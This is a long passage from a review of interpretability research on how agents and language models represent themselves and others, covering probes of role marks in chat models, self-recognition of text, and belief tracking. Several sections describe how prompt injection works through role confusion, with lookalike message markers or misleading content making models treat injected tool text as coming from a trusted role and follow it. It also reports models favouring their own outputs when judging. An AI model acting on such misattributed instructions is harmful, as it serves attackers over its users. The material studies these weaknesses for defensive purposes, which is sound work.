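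The researchers fitted linear decoders to predict where each agent would end up from the activations of every agent's network. With the standard training method, agents came to favour particular landmarks. In one run, an agent finished at the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a decoder could do well by always predicting that landmark. The researchers therefore used agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode.

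A decoder reading one agent's first hidden layer predicted another agent's landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was lower from the second layer and from the raw input, and close to chance from the agent's actions. An agent's own landmark was generally easier to decode than its partners'. The first layer evidently made some information about the partners more explicit, though not necessarily their intentions. The input gave the partners' positions but not their velocities, and the network had no memory, so it could not detect where they were heading. Comparing every agent's distance to each landmark could produce the same result, and would explain why decoding beat chance from the first time step. The study did not intervene on activations, so it shows that the information can be decoded but not that the network uses it.

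The standard agents also generalised badly to new partners. Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks, which left one landmark free. The agent with the 99% favourite completed the task in 78% of episodes when its favourite was free, but in 5% and 2% when one of the other landmarks was free. Agents trained in shuffled order did about equally well with familiar and scripted partners. The researchers did not test the decoders with new partners, but the standard agents' behaviour suggests that they had learned a fixed assignment of agents to landmarks, which left little need to track any agent's goal.

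### Built-in and emergent models of others

These agents' input listed their own position and velocity in fixed places and the other agents' positions elsewhere, so they did not have to discover which body was their own. Some designers also train systems specifically to model other agents. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) cites one example, ToMnet, a 2018 system by Rabinowitz and colleagues that learns to do this by observing the agents' behaviour. If designers train part of a network to predict a partner's goal, decoding the goal from that part shows only that the training worked, not that a model of others emerges from learning to play. Othello-GPT is a cleaner test of emergence, because only the order of the moves distinguishes the two sides.

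Causal work on reinforcement learning has gone further in single-agent settings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the internal plans of an agent that pushes boxes. Edits at the last of three layers made the agent follow a chosen route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along a chosen route in 80.6%. When the edits used directions from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent thus uses representations of its own path and the box's path, but the experiment doesn't test whether it distinguishes itself from other agents, since the box is not an agent.

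Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability work on groups of agents as "anecdotal". Interventions are also harder to evaluate in groups, because changing one action alters what every agent sees next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of games between language models, deals with this by removing directions and letting the game continue, so the measured effect includes later moves.

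### Beliefs of self and others in language models

Zhu and colleagues gave the language model Mistral-7B short stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not see it. In one, a coworker replaces the oat milk in a barista's pitcher with almond milk. Each story ended with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". Linear probes on the model's attention heads predicted whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

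The "self" in the paper's title is the first of these, the view of a reader who knows everything in the story. A probe can detect it in any network that represents whether a statement is true, even if the network does not represent itself as holding a belief. The character's belief is harder to detect. She believes the statement if it is true and she saw the change, or if it is false and she did not. As with the colour of an Othello disc, a linear probe cannot work this out from separate codes for whether the statement is true and whether she saw the change. Probes on most heads performed at chance, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy, which suggests that the network itself had combined the two facts.

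The researchers then steered the heads along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". They tested Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, on questions about what the character believes.

| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random directions | 97% | 33% | 32% |
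| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random directions | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral better at telling the two versions of a story apart. It mostly did not help DeepSeek, which improved on one version but got worse on the other, as would happen if steering favoured the answer that the character is mistaken. When the character had not seen the change, the same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy on two related tasks, from 30% to 40% for predicting actions and from 22% to 38% for inferring beliefs from actions. These results show that the direction can affect answers about beliefs, but steering in general does not show that models normally rely on the direction being steered.

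In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) took activations that Llama-3-70B had computed on one story and patched them into its run on another. In each story, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. Suppose the original story mentions Bob's beer first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is about Carla, so the correct answer is coffee. The patched activation came from the last token of a second story, where the correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Patching at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activation carried a pointer to the drink mentioned first, and the model then looked up that drink in the original story. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the activation already carried the word itself.

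This is evidence that the model uses these representations, and it shows how. But when neither character can see the other, remembering who filled what is nearly enough to answer the question. Stories that state who can see whom are a better test of belief. In those stories, Prakash and colleagues found another signal, which retrieves what the observed character did and adds it to the observer's beliefs. Neither character is the model, and the pointers identify them by their order in the story, much as Othello-GPT identifies the two sides by whose turn it is.

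## Does a chat model mark which messages are its own?

In Othello, a network can tell the two sides apart by counting moves. Counting is less reliable in a chat, because a user may send two messages in a row and tool results may arrive between the model's own messages, so the chat format names the source of each message in a role tag. A model could look up that tag whenever it needs the source, or it could keep a lasting mark on the content of its own messages. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li and colleagues looked for such a mark in 25 chat models from 14 developers, with 7 billion to 320 billion parameters.

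### The same words in three roles

The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as one of a page in a ledger, with no instructions and no "I" or "you". They placed each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, followed by the same user question, so the three versions differed only in how they were labelled. They used half of the texts to fit directions and the other half, which had different wording, for testing.

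At each layer, the average activation over a message gives one point for each of the three versions. Let D with two letters be the distance between two of these points, with A for assistant, U for user and S for system. The distance ratio for the assistant version is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2).

The ratios for the other two versions are calculated the same way. Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the assistant version is 8 units from the user version and 9 from the system version. Then R_A is 2/8.5, or 0.24, while R_U is 9/5, or 1.8, and R_S is 8/5.5, or 1.45. The assistant version has the lowest ratio, which means it stands apart from the other two. A layer counts as having the mark, which Li and colleagues call a self-index, if R_A is the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the test texts. They apply the same test at the last token before the model's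 reply. A model counts as having the mark if any layer after the first third of the network has it at either position.

A model would fail this test if all three distances were 8, because every ratio would be 1, even though a linear probe could read the role perfectly. A model with distances of 7.9, 8 and 8.1 would pass if the user and system versions were consistently the closest pair. If the arrangement were arbitrary, those two would be closest about a third of the time, so the finding that 13 of the 25 models have the mark is weak evidence unless the mark is also large.

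In some models, the difference between the assistant version and the other two is very large. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version differed distinctly from the user and system versions at all 64 layers in every test text, and R_A was already 0.26 after the first layer. In the final third of the message, this difference was still 99% as large as in the first third, whereas the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half. When the researchers instead changed one ordinary word before a user message, such as "hospital" to "school", the resulting difference shrank to 39% of its original size.

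The mark is correlated with a change in what the model predicts. Li and colleagues compared the next-token predictions for the three versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For small differences between activations, the divergence grows with the square of the difference. The divergence between the assistant version and the others, relative to that between user and system, should therefore be about 1/R_A² at the last layer, or about 4 when R_A is 0.5. Across the 25 models, the ranking matched this prediction closely (rank correlation 0.94). The median relative divergence was 5.1 in models that had the mark and could say which messages were theirs, 1.3 in models that had the mark but could not, and 0.46 in models without the mark. In the middle group, the predictions for the assistant version therefore differed from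 the others only slightly more than the user and system predictions differed from each other.

### Saying "I wrote that"

To test recognition, the researchers asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message before the question. They varied the order of the options, and counted a model as recognising its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages.

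| | Recognises its messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the mark | 7 models | 6 models |
| Does not have the mark | 0 models | 12 models |

If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven models that recognise their own messages would be among the 13 with the mark is C(13,7)/C(25,7), or 0.004. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the calculation treats the models as independent and the seven include two from the Qwen3.8 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Counting layers at a threshold of 70% instead of 80% raises the probability to 0.024, although every model that recognises its messages still has the mark.

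Recognition ranged from nearly perfect to marginal. After written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b attributed 97% of its own messages to itself and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from LG, attributed 17% of its own messages and up to 5% of the others to itself. Reasoning helped some models that had the mark, raising Qwen3.8-27B's recognition rate from 77% to 96%. The eight models that could reason but lacked the mark never attributed more than 8% of their own messages to themselves. Recognition was unrelated to scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so it does not look like a by-product of general ability.

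The assistant message opens the conversation in this test, which is unusual, so the researchers repeated the test in 17 models with the message placed after a user's request. Five recognised their own messages, and all five had the mark. The order did matter for Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had no mark and claimed almost no messages as its own when the message came first, but had the mark and recognised its messages when they answered a request.

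### Editing the mark

Li and colleagues then exchanged coordinates between runs, as described earlier, to test whether the models use the mark. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. Along these directions, they removed the mark from the model's own messages and added it to user messages. They edited the message and the tokens after it, but not the role tag or the start of the model's reply. They ran the test on six models, one of them in two modes.

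| Model | "You" for own messages | "You" for user messages | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
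| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removing the coordinates eliminated the claim in every case, so these models need them to recognise a message as their own. Installing them usually created many false claims, but hardly any in GLM-5.3-Flash. The results for MiMo and EXAONE are less precise, because their original gaps are only 32 and 19 percentage points and even random edits closed part of them. Using 64 directions per layer made installation more effective in all seven cases, but it also made the test less specific, since removing 64 random directions closed 8% to 68% of the gap.

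Random directions are a weak control by themselves, but other checks also indicate that the edits did not simply damage the models or make them choose "you" after any disturbance. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, exchanging coordinates between user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 percentage points. All the models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy.

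The researchers also edited one group of tokens or eight neighbouring layers at a time to find where the Qwen and gpt-oss models read the mark. The models read it mainly from the tokens that close the message, and before the last third of the layers. The mark is still present in later layers, but changing it there has little effect on the answer. A probe on those layers could therefore find information that no longer matters to the output, as in the last layers of Othello-GPT.

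### A game that never asks who wrote a message

A single variable for authorship should also affect tasks that don't mention authorship. Li and colleagues tested this with a number-guessing game in which one player, the setter, picks a secret number. One message announces that its writer is the setter. If the model wrote that message, it should say "Go ahead" on its next turn, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. They decided in advance which models qualified for the edits, based on whether the models played correctly without them. MiMo and EXAONE did not qualify because they acted as the setter almost regardless of who had written the announcement.

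The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model acted as the setter, for two versions of the instructions. Before the edits, every model acted as the setter whenever the announcement was its own and never when it was the user's.

| Model | Removal, first version | Removal, second version | Installation, first version | Installation, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
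| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Did not qualify | −100 | Did not qualify | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, and random directions changed the rate by at most 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a second process reads the same mark. This conclusion is convincing for gpt-oss-20b, where both edits have large effects under both versions, but it holds only partly for Qwen3.8-27B. Without reasoning, removing the mark stops Qwen3.8-27B from claiming to have written a message, but the model still acts as the setter in every game. It must get the source from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the role tag, which the edits leave intact. In GLM-5.3-Flash, installing the mark rarely makes the model claim that it wrote a user's message, but often makes it play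 as if it had.

### The role word or the formatting around it?

The three versions of a conversation can differ in more than the role word, because some chat templates, the rules that turn a conversation into tokens, add extra tokens to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before these messages, as a placeholder for reasoning that the model didn't write. Li and colleagues used a template option to leave this block out, and the model's rate of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered without reasoning. The mark also remained at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, too early to count under the study's definition.

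In this mode, recognition depends mostly on the empty block and hardly at all on the word "assistant". That dependence does not fully carry over to other settings. With written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B still claimed 63% of its messages after the block was removed. In the gpt-oss models, hiding the two extra tokens from later positions lowered recognition only from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. With those tokens hidden, replacing the marked coordinates still eliminated the claims.

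Li and colleagues reject the idea that the mark is just a surface feature of the template. One of their arguments is that installation makes a model claim a user message as its own, even though that message has no extra formatting. But the installed coordinates come from a run that did have the extra formatting, and they could carry the effects of that formatting with them. Installation therefore shows that the model uses the coordinates, but not whether the role word or the empty block produced them.

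Another of the paper's arguments is that two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark without any extra formatting, but neither recognises its own messages. All seven models that recognise their messages in the main test have extra formatting, as do four of the six that have the mark but don't recognise their messages. The best counterexample is Gemma-4-31B, which recognises its messages in the second conversation order even though its template adds nothing to them. Extra formatting is therefore not necessary for recognition, although it may account for much of the difference between models.

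The empty block also complicates the explanation of where the mark comes from. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark, and Li and colleagues conjecture that the newer model acquired it through training as an agent. But the older models' templates also lack the empty block, and without reasoning, the newer model's results are much like theirs when the block is removed. The template cannot fully explain the difference, because with reasoning and without the block, Qwen3.8-27B claims 63% of its messages and Qwen3.6-27B claims none.

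The mark can still be a useful sign of the source. In normal use, the block appears only in assistant messages, so a model that uses it is relying on part of the label. Adding an empty reasoning block to a user message would test whether the block alone is enough to make the model classify the message as its own.

### Probes that learn only the tag

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked what happens when the label and the text point to different sources. Because the two agree in ordinary conversations, they instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage under five tags: system, user, tool, assistant and the model's private reasoning. A linear probe trained on these passages gives each content token a probability for each role r,

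p(r) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s·h + b_s),

where h is the activation, and w_r and b_r are the weights and offset for that role. The probe never sees the tag tokens themselves. Random filler text kept it from learning the roles by position.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The average probability of "reasoning" was 85% on the tokens of the model's reasoning, 3% on the user's messages and 5% on the final replies. On the reasoning tokens, it was still 83% after the researchers removed every tag. When they put the whole conversation inside a user message, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" on those tokens was only 2%.

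They repeated the comparison on 200 conversations with four models. Each model wrote its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's style. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the role the text came from.

| Model | User's text, user tag | User's text, tool tag | Model's text, assistant tag | Model's text, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
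| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The wrong tag lowered every figure, so the tag does have an effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the probe favoured "user" over "tool" for the user's text by a factor of 23 under the right tag and 8 under the wrong one. But the tag never outweighed the text. Calling the text's influence "style" is imprecise, since the user's text also differs from the model's in meaning and purpose. Position matters as well. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe read untagged text at the very start of the context almost entirely as system text, but gave a genuine system message inserted at token 100 only a 5% probability of being system text.

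### Do the tag and the style share one signal?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same feature. Their probes do not quite establish this, and in a footnote they limit the claim to overlapping linear projections. The training texts were neutral, so the probe had no examples from which to learn to ignore style. If the directions for the tag and the style overlap, the probe will respond to both even when the network represents them separately.

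Suppose a network writes the tag along (1, 0), with +2 for the reasoning tag and −2 for the user tag, and writes reasoning style along (0.6, 0.8). Neutral text has no style component, so the probe learns to read the first coordinate. A passage in strong reasoning style under a user tag might then have the activation

−2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 4).

The first coordinate is positive, so the probe classifies the passage as reasoning. A later layer that projects onto (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.8·1 − 0.6·4 = −1.6. Style has no effect along this direction, so the negative value correctly indicates a user tag. The probe's mistake therefore doesn't prove that the network has lost the distinction.

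The way Ye and colleagues checked their probes may add to the problem. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, where each message's style matches its tag, so the check could favour probes that respond to style.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) provides evidence that a model can distinguish source from form. It studies a related distinction, whether a passage inside a user message is an instruction or quoted data, and varies that role independently of quotation marks. The strictest test reversed the link between role and format after training, so that a probe relying on format would fail. Probes on hidden states reached an AUROC of about 0.92, while a classifier that used only the format scored 0.51. The texts were simple and schematic, so the result shows that the separation is possible but does not establish that it holds in a long conversation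 full of stylistic cues.

Edelman and colleagues removed style from the training data more completely by training probes to distinguish tool results from other messages in whole conversations made of random tokens. They tested the probes on realistic conversations in which a tool result contained text that passed for a message from someone else. The probes detected over 99% of the cases that had misled the model, with no false alarms, and did better than the best of more than 100 probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. Training on whole conversations, where the role changes from message to message, may explain their advantage.

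A probe trained without meaningful text can thus still detect a mistaken attribution in meaningful text. This supports the view that different cues contribute to a common signal, although many of the test cases combined misleading content with misleading structure. The models' answers partly agreed with the probes. When Edelman and colleagues asked two models about the source of such passages, both attributed every passage to the wrong source, as the probes had. But text designed to influence the answers reduced the rate of wrong attributions to 0% in Gemma 4 31B and 25% in Qwen3.5-27B, while the probes still flagged every case.

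### Content and structure

Style is only one cue a model might use. Edelman and colleagues divide the cues into content, such as style and meaning, and structure, such as the tokens that open and close messages. Lookalike markers can still mislead a model that uses structure, as in Edelman and colleagues' hand-built circuit.

To separate the effects of misleading content and lookalike markers, the researchers asked models whether a message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In one set of conversations, the content suggested the wrong source. In the other, the messages held random web text, which gives no clue to the source, and only lookalike markers were misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely erred on the first set but often did on the second. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The results varied with small changes in the wording of the question, so they do not give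 a stable profile of any model.

A fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that the cues are separate. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly on every ordinary conversation and failed on every misleading one. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist lookalike markers, then tested both on new examples.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against lookalike markers |
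|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lookalikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other lookalike markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each copy learned not to rely on one kind of cue but kept relying on the other. The small transformer trained on artificial conversations had behaved similarly. If training had taught the copies to use only the genuine tag, both kinds of error should have disappeared together.

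### Do the results conflict?

The findings of Li and colleagues seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, although both studies include some of the same models. gpt-oss-20b attributes 78% of neutral texts to itself when they are under the assistant tag and none when they are under a user tag. But a probe on the same model assigns 85% probability to the model's replies being assistant text when they are tagged as tool output.

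Differences between the texts explain most of the contradiction. A description of a ledger page doesn't sound like a user or an assistant, so the tag is the only evidence of its source. A real reply contains plenty of other evidence, which can outweigh the tag. Ye and colleagues' own probes depend on the tag leaving a readable trace in neutral text, since the researchers used only probes that could identify the tags of new web passages.

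Behaviour fits this account too. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a planted error such as "5 × 16 = 96" had little style of its own, and its label strongly affected whether models corrected it. In one model, repeating the error within the model's own reasoning raised the rate of explicit correction by only 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the outside label added another 47 points. The internal mechanism is less clear, because a probe on the model's final layer could not predict which errors the model would correct.

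The studies also looked at different tokens. Ye and colleagues averaged their readings over the content of a message, whereas the edits by Li and colleagues suggest that models rely mainly on the tokens that close it. The content tokens could therefore reflect the style while the closing tokens preserve the tag. This separation cannot be complete, because models give wrong answers about the source when the content is misleading. Ye and colleagues found that the more strongly a probe classifies injected text as coming from a trusted role, the more often the model follows the instructions in it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to newer Qwen and Gemma models and compared injected text with harmless text in the same template. The AUROC in this exploratory test ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, so the readings are informative but far from decisive.

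A model can also represent the sources of its instructions well enough and still follow the wrong one, so obeying the wrong instruction doesn't prove that the model mistook its source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied direct conflicts between system and user instructions in eight models. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of these conflicts, although its activations contained a readable signal about how it would resolve them.

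A direct test would combine the two designs by placing a model's own replies and people's messages under both assistant and user tags, then measuring the eight coordinates that Li and colleagues edited. If Ye and colleagues are right about a single shared signal, a model's reply under a user tag should already have coordinates close to the "mine" value, and replacing them should stop the model from treating the reply as its own. If the coordinates instead follow the tag regardless of style, the model must handle style elsewhere.

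## Does a model recognise its own writing from the text alone?

If someone pastes a model's earlier reply into a user message, the role tag gives the wrong source, and the model can recognise the text as its own only from the wording. Researchers disagree about whether models do this. Much of the disagreement comes from their using different comparisons, because telling a model's own text from a person's is much easier than telling it from another model's.

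### Paired texts and the better answer

In paired presentation, a model is given two texts and must identify which one it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports positive results with this design on news summaries. In one series of fine-tuned models, the recognition score for one-sentence summaries was 0.63 after 2 training examples and 0.90 after 500. The models' preference for their own summaries rose at almost the same rate, from 0.62 to 0.90. In another series, the recognition score fell with fine-tuning, from 0.59 to 0.45.

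The link between recognition and preference may arise because a model prefers text it recognises as its own, or because it labels the text it prefers as its own. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for the second explanation in ten models. Each model wrote "security questions" whose answers should help it identify itself. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each then had to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates.

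Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both models usually chose Opus's answer. If both had simply preferred Opus's answers to the same degree, the two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 118%, so recognition contributes perhaps nine points to each, if anything. When asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the models showed roughly the same pattern. Some questions produced over 90% accuracy, but often because a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting identified the model.

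*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a third study, by Laine and colleagues, in which some models performed clearly above chance and others did not.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed models one text at a time, so the models could not pick the better of two answers. They asked ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written each of 1,000 texts, 100 from each model. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words.

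A model can score below 90% and still recognise its own writing. If it said "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others, it would clearly be distinguishing them, yet its accuracy would be 78%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of its own texts that it finds, would be 0.35. None of the ten models reached 0.30, so the negative result holds up reasonably well. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to name the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named models in the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of those texts.

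These answers also depend on how readily a model claims authorship. In one case, GPT-5's written reasoning leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise. A useful test therefore has to separate a model's ability to tell texts apart from its tendency to say "I wrote this".

### A test on one small model

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether the model could recognise its own writing from the text alone, using about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. Three datasets (CNN, XSUM and DOLLY) contain human-written summaries of news or Wikipedia articles, or answers drawn from them. The fourth, SAD, contains passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, which the model had to continue from their opening lines.

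In the paired version, the model at first did surprisingly well, even against text from other models. But it was using length as a clue, since its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the datasets. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's, though mostly less well. Its ability to tell it from other chat models' writing disappeared or weakened sharply.

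In single presentation, the model sees one text and answers "Yes" or "No". Ackerman and Panickssery measured how often the probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after the matching human text, instead of counting the answers. Guessing gives 50% on this measure, and a model that rarely answers "Yes" can still score 100%.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without the source article or instructions |
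|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, three or four short sentences | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM, one sentence | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY, summaries and extracted facts | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD, longer continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The chat model scored significantly above chance on every dataset except DOLLY. Without the source article, it could no longer recognise its summaries, and on XSUM it did worse than chance. It may therefore have recognised what it would include in a summary, as well as how it would phrase it.

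Familiarity would have been a better guide than whatever the model used. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text of T tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

In the SAD dataset, the model's continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs. Yet perplexity barely correlated with the model's paired judgments on any dataset (0.16 at most).

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned its own style during the training that turned it into an assistant. The models' use of text length supports this, since the chat model correctly attributed longer texts to itself, while the base model attributed them to someone else. The base model's failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have the relevant information but be unable to apply it to a question about "you".

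### A direction for claiming authorship

To find the internal basis of these judgments, the researchers selected 734 pairs that the chat model had judged confidently and correctly. They asked the model about each text again, with options such as "Someone else" and "Me", and balanced which option was A and which was B. The model judged both texts correctly in 290 pairs. For each layer, the researchers used these pairs to calculate a *self-recognition vector*, the mean difference between the activations for the model's own texts and for the human texts.

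Such a vector could encode only a tendency to output certain words. The researchers therefore built a second vector from prompts that made the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words such as "I" or "He". They then removed the part of the first vector that lay along the second.

Adding the cleaned vector at layers 14 to 16, at moderate strength, made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. On an unrelated task about people's names, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, and subtracting it at high strength had a modest effect. When the researchers removed the vector from the model's activations at the point of answering, the share of texts it claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%, and the unrelated tasks were unaffected.

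The cleaning was incomplete. When asked for the Roman numeral for one, the steered model wrongly chose option A, "V", over option B, "I". It also claimed to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot. But when option A was "I am not the author" and option B was "The author is myself", it chose B, so its bias towards the letter A was weaker than the steering's effect on its claims of authorship.

In another experiment, the researchers added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the point where the model answers. This also changed the model's answers, even in paired presentation, where the model answers "1" or "2" and a bias toward the word "I" can't explain the change. This is the best evidence that the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as what it outputs. The signal naturally present in those tokens seems to matter much less, since removing the vector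 from them lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in only 53% to 58% of trials.

### Why complete control can coexist with weak recognition

Steering gave the researchers complete control over whether the model claimed to have written a text, although its accuracy without steering was at most 66%. Suppose the model claims a text as its own when its activation along the vector is above 0, and that this activation averages 0.2 for its own texts and −0.2 for human texts, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

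| Amount added | Own texts claimed | Human texts claimed | Pairs in which the own text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 42% | 61% |
| +4 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| −4 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 61% |

Steering moves all the texts across the threshold together but adds no information about who wrote them. In the real model, activation along the vector correlated only weakly with the probability of claiming authorship (0.11 for the model's own SAD texts).

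The removal experiment has the same limitation. Removing the vector lowered claims of authorship for both the model's texts and human texts. This shows that the model relies on the vector to claim authorship, but not that it uses the vector to tell the two kinds of text apart. An edit that improved recognition would have to raise claims for the model's texts and lower them for human texts.

### One network in many characters

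Larger models may recognise their own writing much better. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one-sentence news summaries, 20 written by the model and 20 by people. The model gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones, and 90% of its judgments were right.

G. then had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian and a pirate, and asked it who had written them, both in each character and as the ordinary assistant. The assistant gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same model had written both. It also gave "Me" about as high a probability for the base model's summaries as for its own. The judgment evidently depends on how closely a text matches the assistant's way of writing, not on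 which model wrote it.

Entropy predicts much of this pattern. At each position, the model gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

is low when the model is confident about what comes next. For each character, G. compared the average entropy when the assistant read the character's summaries with the average when the character read them. The larger this gap, the less often the assistant claimed the summaries (correlation −0.81).

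Comparing the reader's entropy with the writer's fails when extended to other readers. By that comparison, a pirate should reject a dragon's summaries, but it claimed them with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For distinctive characters such as these, comparing the reader with the assistant worked better, whoever had written the text. G. tried 23 possible reference characters, and the assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive readers.

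G. suggests that the model carries out a likelihood-ratio test, in which the assistant stands in for every other possible author. If a character c and the assistant are equally likely authors beforehand, the probability that c wrote the text x is

P(mine) = 1 / (1 + exp(ln q_A(x) − ln q_c(x))),

where q_c and q_A are the probabilities that the model gives the text as that character and as the assistant. The table applies this to a pirate reading two invented texts.

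| Writer | ln q as pirate | ln q as assistant | ln q as writer | P(mine) against assistant | P(mine) against writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | −48 | −51 | −42 | 95% | 0.2% |
| Librarian | −45 | −40 | −39 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The model predicts the dragon's text poorly when playing the pirate, but better than it does as the assistant, so it wrongly identifies the text as the pirate's. It would have avoided this mistake by also checking how well it predicts the text as the dragon. G. argues that the model cannot easily make that comparison, because its prompt sets up the pirate and its training set up the assistant, but nothing has told it to consider a dragon.

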